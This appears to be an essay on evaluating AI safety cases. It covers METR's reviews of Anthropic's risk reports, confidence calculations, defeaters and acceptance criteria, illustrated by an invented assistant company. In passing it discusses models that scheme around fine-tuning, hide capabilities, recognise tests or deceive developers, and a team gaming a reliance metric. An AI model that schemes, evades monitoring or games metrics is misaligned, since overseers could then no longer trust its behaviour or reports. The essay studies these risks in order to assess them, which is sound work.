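This moves the dispute from the harm to *s*, which is usually also a judgement. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either would make an absence of evidence less informative. When an argument relies on an absence of evidence, the writer should state the estimate of *s* as a separate claim and support it with trials in which someone plants a known problem and counts how often the search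 finds it.

Such trials are hard to arrange for slow harms. Nobody can ethically make volunteers lose autonomy to see whether the company's indicators detect it. The company could at least check whether its reliance survey identifies the people who later failed the decision test. If it doesn't, a year of survey results showing no problem would be little evidence that users had kept their autonomy.

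### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's verdict as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

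METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

METR had been more critical of the equivalent section in Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026. Anthropic argued in that section that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

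A reviewer can accept a safety case's conclusion and still reject the argument for it. The argument matters even when the conclusion is correct, because the developer will probably reuse it for the next, more capable model, and faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer for one model may reach the wrong one for the next.

A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its claims follow from one another, and can notice a missing rating or a sum that doesn't fit its parts, but cannot check whether the developer describes the evidence accurately. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

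### Harms left out of scope

A safety case can benefit from a narrow scope. A developer who examines three dangers properly may do more good than one who devotes a page each to thirty. But leaving a harm out of a sum has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero, and readers easily forget that the final rating covers only the harms within the scope.

The three threats Anthropic assesses do not include cyber-attacks, although cybersecurity incidents helped to raise the misalignment rating. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd but accepts that a cyber-attack may not be catastrophic enough by itself. The misalignment section excludes honest mistakes, careless code and misalignment that first arises in future models, but it does consider whether today's models could corrupt later ones. Anthropic discusses labour market disruption mainly in separate economic research.

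The misalignment section covers a model that manipulates the decisions of an organisation it works in, and one of the eight pathways concerns decisions within major governments, but the section doesn't cover the manipulation of ordinary users. Loss of autonomy is not among the three threats. Gradual disempowerment comes closest to being included, because the section on automated research considers shifts of power within and between nations and the possibility that humans lose control. However, a slow decline in people's influence as they delegate more decisions would not fit easily in that section.

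The structure of a safety argument can exclude slow harms even if nobody decides to exclude them. This would happen if the invented company borrowed Anthropic's structure. An assistant that gives well-meant advice may not be misaligned, and even if it were, none of the eight pathways would cover a user who gradually loses the ability to make decisions. The restriction to catastrophic harm would exclude any remaining cases, because each conversation does very little damage. The company could then rate its risk as low while 200,000 people lost the ability to make decisions alone.

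Anthropic argues that its list of eight pathways is sufficient because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and has a strong case on each pathway. Mowshowitz replies that if a developer can defeat eight dangers it listed itself, that is weak evidence that it can defeat a ninth. The evidence would be better if the eight were a "held out test set", meaning dangers the developer had not considered when it designed its precautions. A developer could approximate this by asking outsiders to write their own list of pathways and then checking how many its existing precautions would stop.

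The companies' safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for, differ in how they treat manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, but dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would address the risk by other means, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons, but has no threat model for manipulation of the public. Researchers have published a safety-case template for the narrower danger that a model manipulates its developer's staff.

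All three companies signed the European Code in 2025, so they must assess harmful manipulation in the models it covers, even if their own frameworks do not track it. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must justify the developer's framework as well as show that the developer followed it. A writer who leaves manipulation out of a safety case because the framework does not track it must therefore still explain why a system can be safe enough without such tracking.

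The explanation should distinguish between harms that are small and harms that are hard to estimate. A developer needs some evidence about a harm before calling it small, because without evidence the harm could be any size. The invented company's safety case excludes people who never use the assistant but live with someone who does. The company has no basis for calling the effect on these people negligible. It can truthfully say only that nobody has studied them, that there could be millions of them, and that its claim about the assistant's safety does not cover them.

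## Checking how much confidence the argument deserves

A safety case can admit every gap its writers know about and still contain a mistake that none of them noticed. A reader therefore has to judge both how likely the harm is if the argument is right and how likely the argument is to be right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to listening to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have come true 19 times out of 20, the listener can be 95 per cent confident in the next one. That figure describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather. A reader can also accept a conclusion while doubting the argument for it, as METR did when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment but questioned its method.

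A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. For someone with no prior opinion, the invented company's trial gives about 88 per cent confidence that the rise after twelve weeks is at most one percentage point, and about 97.5 per cent confidence that it is at most 1.3 points. But the weaker claim would allow 260,000 extra cases instead of 200,000.

### Adding the risk of a flawed argument

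Doubt about an argument matters most when the argument puts the risk very low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, derive a correction for it. Let *X* mean that the harm occurs and *A* that the argument is sound. A calculated risk of one in a million is then only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of harm if the argument is sound. The harm could also occur when the argument is flawed. These two cases do not overlap and together cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to the total:

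*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose that the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the harm has a 1 per cent chance of occurring if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed. If the developer improved the system until the calculated risk was one in a billion, the total would barely change, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

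The correction is smaller, relative to the estimate, when the calculated risk is substantial. The company's experts had a median estimate of 2 per cent. If their reasoning is flawed, a reviewer might fall back on 12 per cent, the estimate for the twelve-week effect based on the trial alone. A 10 per cent chance of a flaw then raises the estimate only to 3 per cent. But a 50 per cent chance raises it to 7 per cent, and the assistant would fail if the company's limit were 5 per cent.

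One objection is that a flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the argument suggests. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but a risk of one in a million can rise much further than it can fall. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one, and the risks cancel out.

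They also apply the formula to their own paper. A reader who is 90 per cent sure that the correction is mistaken, and that calculated risks should stand as they are, should still average the two figures in the example above, giving 90 per cent of the weight to one in a million and 10 per cent to one in 10,000. The result is about one in 90,000, eleven times the calculated risk.

The weakest input to the formula is the probability of harm if the argument is flawed. A bad argument for safety does not make a system dangerous, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what this probability is for a particle accelerator. Raising the estimate from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent raises the final answer almost fiftyfold. The formula is still useful, because a developer who reports a tiny risk must explain why the system would probably be safe even if the main argument for its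 safety failed.

### How arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating, a gap in theory. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

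The invented company could make all three kinds of error. Its theory might be wrong if autonomy depends more on people's values than on the skill its test measures. Its model might be wrong if the volunteers don't resemble its users. Its analysts could miscount the failed tests.

When a risk estimate is very small, the chance of a serious error in the argument behind it can be much larger than the risk itself. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of medical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals give theirs. Retractions understate the error rate, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though a mistake can kill. These figures don't measure the error rate of safety cases, but they make it hard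 to believe that a safety case has only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance that it would produce matter capable of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. The safety argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and Moon having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had run for five years.

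A second argument reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion if it can hold where the main one fails. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments to show that any black holes made there would be harmless. They should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays without being destroyed. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

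In the one-in-a-million example, suppose the developer adds a second argument that also has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about one in 500,000. But if there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a single mistake undermines both, the total risk is still around one in 20,000. The company would gain little from a second trial that used the same decision test, because a fault in the test would undermine both trials.

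### Assurance 2.0 and a cyber-attack case

Ord and colleagues treat the argument as a whole, while reviewers using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, examine it claim by claim. The writer starts with a positive case, in which each step follows logically from the claims below it. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. Any doubts that remain must be small enough for the developer to accept openly.

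Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as another trial in which users lost the ability to decide alone. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that raters could guess which volunteers had used the assistant. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, the company's measurements over twelve weeks could all be accurate and still not show what happens in a year.

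Barrett and colleagues tried the method on frontier AI by expanding part of a published template for arguing that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part claims that if a new kind of attack emerged that no test could anticipate, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. For each piece of evidence, they gave one illustrative probability that it establishes the claim and another that a necessary condition holds, such as a shutdown drill being realistic.

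| Claim | Evidence establishes it | Condition holds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The three steps also have to follow each other without delay, which is assigned a probability of 0.8. Multiplying this by the three results gives a confidence of about 0.17 in the seven-day claim. This product method assumes that the doubts are independent. A more cautious method, the sum of doubts, subtracts each probability from 1 and adds up the differences. Here they total 1.5, which is more than 1, so the minimum confidence this method can guarantee is zero.

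Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. Each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3 per cent, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. An argument with 100 such parts would need about 99.95 per cent for each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system.

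The same arithmetic applies to the company's argument. Suppose a reviewer is 88 per cent confident that the rise was within the limit after twelve weeks, 60 per cent confident that it would then stay there for a year, and 80 per cent confident that the volunteers resemble the users. The product, 42 per cent, is the reviewer's confidence that the whole argument holds. The remaining 58 per cent is not the chance of harm, because users could stay within the limit even if the volunteers were unlike them. The claim would then be true even though the argument for it had failed.

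Low results are partly due to the method, because every extra claim lowers the product. A writer who splits one vague step into five precise ones can therefore end up with a lower figure than a less careful writer. Barrett and colleagues conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that the figures are better for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether to release a system. They found the process more useful than the number, because it forces writers to state conditions they would otherwise leave out.

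They also had difficulty with Assurance 2.0's requirement to assess the risk of any remaining doubt, because their doubt was whether monitoring would detect attacks that nobody has yet imagined. Slow harms pose the same difficulty, which a company would face if it promised to watch for unforeseen effects on autonomy after release.

### A panel of language models

The calculation needs probabilities for the lowest claims, and Barrett and colleagues tested whether language models could supply them. They ran a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which played 40 roles such as economist and futurist over up to five rounds. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

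On 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's users, even though the users had access to more recent information. But calibration alone is a weak test. If 40 of the questions had turned out "yes", a panel that answered 40 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

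The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to prove correct. It gave seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, including the worry that serious attacks may stay secret. It gave the eighth, that models might scheme to get round fine-tuning, 19 per cent. If the eight were independent, there would be about a one in 3,700 chance that all of them were wrong. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to deal with most of the defeaters.

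When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They regard this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts. But copies of one model, like Lorenz and Fritz's personas, add little beyond a single opinion. They also did not use the panel's estimates in the seven-day calculation, so the trial does not show whether such a panel would produce a trustworthy figure for a whole safety case.

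### Finding the doubts that matter

Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own arguments because they want the product released. Barrett and colleagues compare the remedy, deliberately challenging the argument, to a trial in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each argue one side. The people who wrote the safety case challenge it first, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Coworkers who were not involved then look for faults, followed by outsiders. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in an American missile defence system. One reviewer attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the team had not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

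Until someone resolves a defeater, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim it affects, and every claim above it, as unsupported. Since a team cannot investigate everything at once, Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that attack the logic or would force a major redesign. They rank the others by a score:

(probability that the defeater is correct + gain in confidence if it is wrong) / effort to find out

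In Barrett and colleagues' example, the doubt about detecting attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or about 1.4. The doubt about whether managers would follow the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or about 0.85, so the team would investigate detection first. The gains in confidence (0.08 and 0.03) hardly affect the scores because they are much smaller than the probabilities (0.75 and 0.65), so Barrett and colleagues recommend testing other weights.

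It is less clear how much confidence a resolved defeater should add. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) relates confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that the writers have dealt with. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure called Baconian probability, which gives the number of defeaters resolved and the total found, so a team that had resolved nine of ten would write 9|10. A team could improve this score by inventing trivial defeaters and dismissing them, so a reviewer should read the list of defeaters as well as the count. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level.

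### NASA's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA tested whether such calculations deserve trust. They reviewed 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five of the techniques used Bayesian networks, which link claims by conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory, the source of Belief and Plausibility, or related methods, and one used weighted averages.

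"An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments" examined 12 techniques. Where possible, it reproduced each technique's published example, then changed the example to see whether the answer remained plausible. It found counterexamples for nine techniques. The other three were not tested, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

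Six techniques for rating confidence in a safety argument let good evidence hide bad evidence. In a counterexample to one of them, the evidence suggests that engineers have dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards, and the technique rates the support for the safety claim at 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence on one hazard with a strong indication that it remained, the rating fell only to 0.77. The technique still treated the argument as acceptable, although an engineer would want to investigate that hazard before anyone used the system.

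Three techniques were also sensitive to how the analyst divided the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the rating fell from 0.77 to 0.08. The company could exploit a technique like this by listing loss of autonomy separately for work, money, family and twenty other topics, so that one bad result would hardly affect the total.

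Other failures were specific to one technique. A questionnaire about the quality of a list of hazards asked whether information existed on the staff's competence, so two engineers with a well-documented history of incompetence would receive full marks. In another technique, when an analyst's confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

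Only two of the techniques came with any empirical assessment. One was an experiment with 31 master's students, whose answers the researchers apparently used both to set up the technique and to test it. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, which measures the experts' opinion of the technique rather than its accuracy. Graydon and Holloway conclude that, without strong and direct evidence of accuracy, there is "no plausible justification" for relying on these techniques to decide which critical systems to use. They do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong.

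Practitioners also seem to doubt quantitative methods. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 people interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* had a negative view of these methods, and only one had a positive view.

### What the proponents reply

Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique may work well in general and fail only in odd cases, as its supporters could argue, but they say that showing this would take studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar results, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last check would be hard to make for a harm that leaves no accident record.

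Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply more directly in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. Evidence that a hazard remains would therefore stop the assessment before anyone could average that evidence into a confidence score. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. For example, American officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can mislead too. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on unjustified risk figures despite engineers' concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

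Bloomfield and Rushby also no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts calculations for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on the argument's content. The choice of formula now depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. Suppose two different kinds of evidence each give 90 per cent confidence in the same claim, and either would be enough. The product method would give 81 per cent, as if both had to succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is actually 99 per cent if their possible failures are independent, and 90 per cent if they would always fail together.

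This answers much of the complaint about the cyber-attack trial, although the seven-day claim does need all three of its steps to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their new method also avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That removes a reason to reject the method but doesn't show that it predicts which systems are safe. The method also leaves much of the assessment to reviewers, who judge whether the argument is sound without a formula to check their judgment. For now, the figures seem most useful for finding which claim would benefit from more investigation.

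### The case for established practice

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases have a more basic problem than their calculations, because AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the practice behind it. Many AI safety cases justify releasing a finished system on the grounds that tests have found no serious problem. In aviation, tests are only one step. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the safety case records those decisions from the start of development until the engine is retired.

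Researchers recommend safety cases for AI partly because nuclear power and aviation have used them for decades. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot appeal to that record if they leave out the methods those industries use.

They want developers to identify hazards and remove those they can, then make the remaining harms less likely or less severe and record who has accepted the risk that is left. A hazard log tracks each danger and the action taken on it. Their example argument addresses a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, it covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

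Their discussion of weapons also shows why the log should cover more than one harm. Training a model on human feedback can make it refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree with users. Whoever is responsible for the risk must knowingly accept that side effect. A team that assessed only weapons could reduce that risk while making the model worse for users' autonomy, without recording the trade-off.

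The invented company's log might begin with its designers' decision to have the assistant recommend a choice instead of first asking what the user thought. The log would include their reason, the name of the person responsible and later evidence, such as the trial result. The current safety case starts with the trial, so it doesn't cover whether a different design would have avoided the problem.

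The contrast with AI research is partly a matter of degree, since Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss the whole life of a system, though briefly. Established practice has also had failures, including the Nimrod, and there is little empirical evidence that it makes systems safer. The example Feakins and colleagues give shows how to arrange an argument, using published research as evidence, but does not test whether the result would be more reliable. Their advice still suits slow harms particularly well, because much of the evidence about a year's use can only be gathered after release.

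### Warning signs for a reviewer

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, often shows in the evidence a writer chooses to include. The company claims that the rise will stay within the limit for a year, and it cites the three experts who put the chance of a larger rise at 2 per cent or less. It consulted five experts but left out the two who said 10 and 25 per cent. A reviewer can catch this by asking for every result the company obtained and when it chose its tests and thresholds. Barrett and colleagues give another example, in which a developer argues that a model lacks an ability after testing it on an unusually hard task.

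The same three experts are also a case of evidence counted twice. They saw the trial results before they answered, so their opinions partly repeat the trial. Suppose that, after the trial, a reviewer gives the one-year claim a 60 per cent chance of being true. If experts who had read the trial would be reassuring 90 per cent of the time when the claim was true and 80 per cent of the time when it was false, their reassurance raises the figure only to

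0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 63 per cent

If a separate long-term study would give a reassuring result only 20 per cent of the time when the claim is false, such a result would raise confidence in the claim to 87 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also warn that claims can fail for the same reason, for example when one overstretched team is responsible for monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. A reviewer can find such overlaps by listing the data, people and methods behind each claim and looking for any that appear more than once.

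Untested assumptions are easiest to find where an argument moves from what someone measured to what the reader wants to know. The company measured how people answered dilemmas on paper and drew conclusions about decisions in people's lives. It could test this step by following some volunteers through a real choice, such as whether to renew a lease. It also assumes that few people in the comparison group used a rival chatbot, which it could check by asking them. When an assumption is easy to test and nobody has tested it, the reviewer should find out why.

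A safety case with no recorded objections probably had no determined critic. The reviewer should expect to see the defeaters the writers considered, including any they could not answer, and the names of outsiders who looked for more. The company's argument lists no defeaters, although critics could already object that its decision test does not measure changes in people's values. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an evaluator's signed statement should identify what evidence could disprove the case. For the company, that evidence might be a one-year trial in which the rise exceeded one point, or a follow-up in which users who lived alone failed the test far more often than everyone else.

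## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The hypothetical company has a range of estimates, an argument with known weaknesses and a list of objections. Someone still has to decide whether to release the assistant. An acceptance criterion is a rule for making that decision. It is fixed in advance because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can always choose one that its product meets.

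### Criteria with and without a probability

Older industries often write their criteria as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

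ALARP can partly work without a probability, because the operator mainly has to judge whether a further precaution is worth the burden it imposes. Suppose the assistant asked users what they were inclined to do before it recommended anything, and this cut the rise in lost autonomy from 0.6 to 0.4 percentage points, sparing 40,000 of the 20 million users. The company would have to add the question unless it could show that the burden on everyone else clearly outweighed this benefit. But a dangerous product with no affordable remedy would also pass unless there were an upper limit on risk, and applying that limit requires some estimate of the risk.

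AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. They can test whether a model has reached one. Ziosi and colleagues object that the thresholds mainly show whether a harm is possible and often leave out circumstances that affect how likely it is, such as who might attack. Thresholds also work poorly for risks that a model's performance does not reveal. Loss of autonomy is probably one of these, since a fairly ordinary assistant could cause it.

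The company could instead limit a proxy indicator, for example by requiring average reported reliance to stay below 30 on a 100-point scale, which staff could check every month. But nobody knows what reliance score corresponds to a lost ability to decide, so a limit of 30 would be as arbitrary as 20 or 40. A team under pressure to meet the limit might also train the assistant to tell users how independent they are, which could lower the score without protecting anyone.

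Another option is to compare the product with existing technology. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no riskier than the existing state of the art. AI developers make similar comparisons, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. An assistant that passes when compared with a rival chatbot might therefore fail if the baseline were a patient friend.

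### Limits fixed in advance, with a margin

Under the European Commission's Code, developers must describe and justify their criteria for accepting risk in a written framework before they release a model. For each of the four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They may add other measures to a tier, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. For other risks, they may replace tiers with a different kind of criterion only if tiers don't suit the risk.

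The company could therefore use its one-point limit for loss of autonomy, but for manipulation it would need a tier based on capability. It might define that tier by how many people change their minds in a persuasion experiment, though this would count honest persuasion along with manipulation unless the experiment separated them.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for changes in the source of the risk (such as a model that improves after testing), weaknesses in the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards. The company might set its limit at 0.7 points instead of one. Its trial result of 0.6 would meet the stricter limit, but the top of the trial's interval, 1.3, would exceed even the original one. The margin is therefore of little use until the company also decides which figure to compare with the limit.

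Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks often lack the required margins. The frameworks also differ in what happens at a threshold. At Meta, reaching a threshold leads to outcomes such as withholding a model or stopping its development, while at Anthropic and OpenAI it triggers specified safeguards. This makes it hard for outsiders to compare what different companies consider acceptable. The Code leaves much of this open. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final version had cut back the detail on what frameworks should contain and relied more on general principles.

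In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI developers set their own limits. The invented company chose its threshold partly because a stricter one would have made the trial too expensive. The Commission can at least question such choices. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, which can include requests for information, access to models and recalls.

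### One range, several decisions

Suppose the company decided before the trial that it would release the assistant only if the chance of exceeding the one-point threshold was at most 0.20. It now has a Belief of 0.12 and a Plausibility of 0.32, so the limit falls between them. The decision depends on how the company treats the 0.20 of ignorance that separates the two figures. (That this equals the limit is a coincidence.)

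| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the lower figure | 0.12 | Release |
| Ignore the ignorance | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.68) = 0.15 | Release |
| Weigh the two figures, with 30 per cent on the upper | 0.3 × 0.32 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.18 | Release |
| Weigh the two figures equally | 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.22 | Hold back |
| Act on the upper figure | 0.32 | Hold back |
| Minimise the largest regret | 1.28 for release, 0.88 for holding back | Hold back |
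| Gather more evidence first | The limit lies between 0.12 and 0.32 | Run another study |

Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available. To calculate it, the company needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Its limit of 0.20 implies that releasing a harmful assistant is four times as bad as withholding a harmless one, because the two choices then have equal expected regret when the probability of harm is 0.20 (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). The company finds the largest expected regret from releasing the assistant by counting all the ignorance as harm, which gives 0.32 × 4 = 1.28. It finds the largest expected regret from withholding the assistant by counting all the ignorance as no harm, which gives 0.88 × 1 = 0.88.

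Such disagreement between rules is normal. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) describes an investor choosing among stocks whose returns depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. After Denœux removes one stock that never returns more than another, four remain, and each ranks first under at least one of five standard rules.

Every rule also has a known weakness. Choosing the option with the best worst case can mean giving up a large possible gain for a slightly higher minimum. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives an example in which one option is worth between 4.8 and 6.0 and another between 4.7 and 950. Someone who compares only the worst cases chooses the first option because its minimum is 0.1 higher, and gives up the chance of getting 950.

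An option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. In Denœux's example, adding a stock that the investor would not buy under the regret rule changes which of the old stocks ranks first. A company could therefore change its decision by adding an alternative it never meant to pursue.

The result of dividing the ignorance equally depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. Denœux shows that an investor who treats all scenarios as equally likely can end up choosing a different stock after splitting one scenario according to whether there is life on Mars. The company's result can change in the same way. With two outcomes, harm and no harm, half of the ignorance goes to harm and the total is 0.22. If the analysts split "no harm" into "no effect" and "an effect below one point", only a third goes to harm. The total falls to 0.19, and the assistant passes without any new evidence.

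Weighing the best and worst cases has better theoretical support. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that, for decisions made in complete ignorance, a few reasonable conditions imply that only the best and worst results of each option should matter. Their proof does not determine how much weight each result should get. The company would release the assistant if it put up to 40 per cent of the weight on the upper figure, and hold it back if it put more weight there. Denœux mentions that this weight can be interpreted as the decision-maker's own probability that the missing information will turn out badly. A company that chooses the weight after seeing the range is in effect choosing the decision, so it should set the weight when it sets the limit.

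### When to wait for more evidence

Gathering more evidence before deciding makes sense if a feasible study could change the decision. Suppose an independent year-long study provided evidence of 0.45 against the harm and none for it, and left 0.55 as ignorance. Combining this with the earlier evidence by Dempster's rule would lower Plausibility from 0.32 to about 0.19, and the assistant would then pass even under the most cautious rule. A study too short or too small to provide that much evidence would delay the decision without settling it.

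More testing of single conversations would probably not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much someone can learn from 520 tests with no harmful output. Suppose the model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 times or once in 2,000, and both rates seem equally likely at first. The 520 clean tests raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50 to about 56 per cent. If the two rates were one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the probability would rise to just 50.07 per cent.

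Some philosophers object that if a person's probabilities are ranges, two options can be impossible to rank, which leads to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that ranges are meant to represent this inability to rank. That defends ranges as a description of belief, but it does not help a company choose. Because waiting holds back the product, the company should set a date by which it will decide with whatever evidence it has.

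### The case for precaution

The Code's preamble endorses the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess because data are missing or poor. The principle suits slow harms because the evidence may be complete only after the damage is done. If loss of autonomy takes five years to become obvious, a company that waits for proof will have exposed its users to it throughout that time.

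High stakes strengthen the argument. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* applies it to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and says that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 per cent chance of it arriving within five years. A commenter replies that the probability for any particular decade should start far below 1 per cent and rise only with evidence. They disagree about which side has to produce evidence, and the company faces the same question about its assistant.

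Lohn expects that experts' ignorance about AI may produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures and lead to more aggressive policy. This could be a strength, since it stops companies from treating a lack of research as reassurance. But precaution can also go too far, because a regulator who always acted on the upper figure would ban any product that nobody had studied, since its Plausibility would be 1 for every harm.

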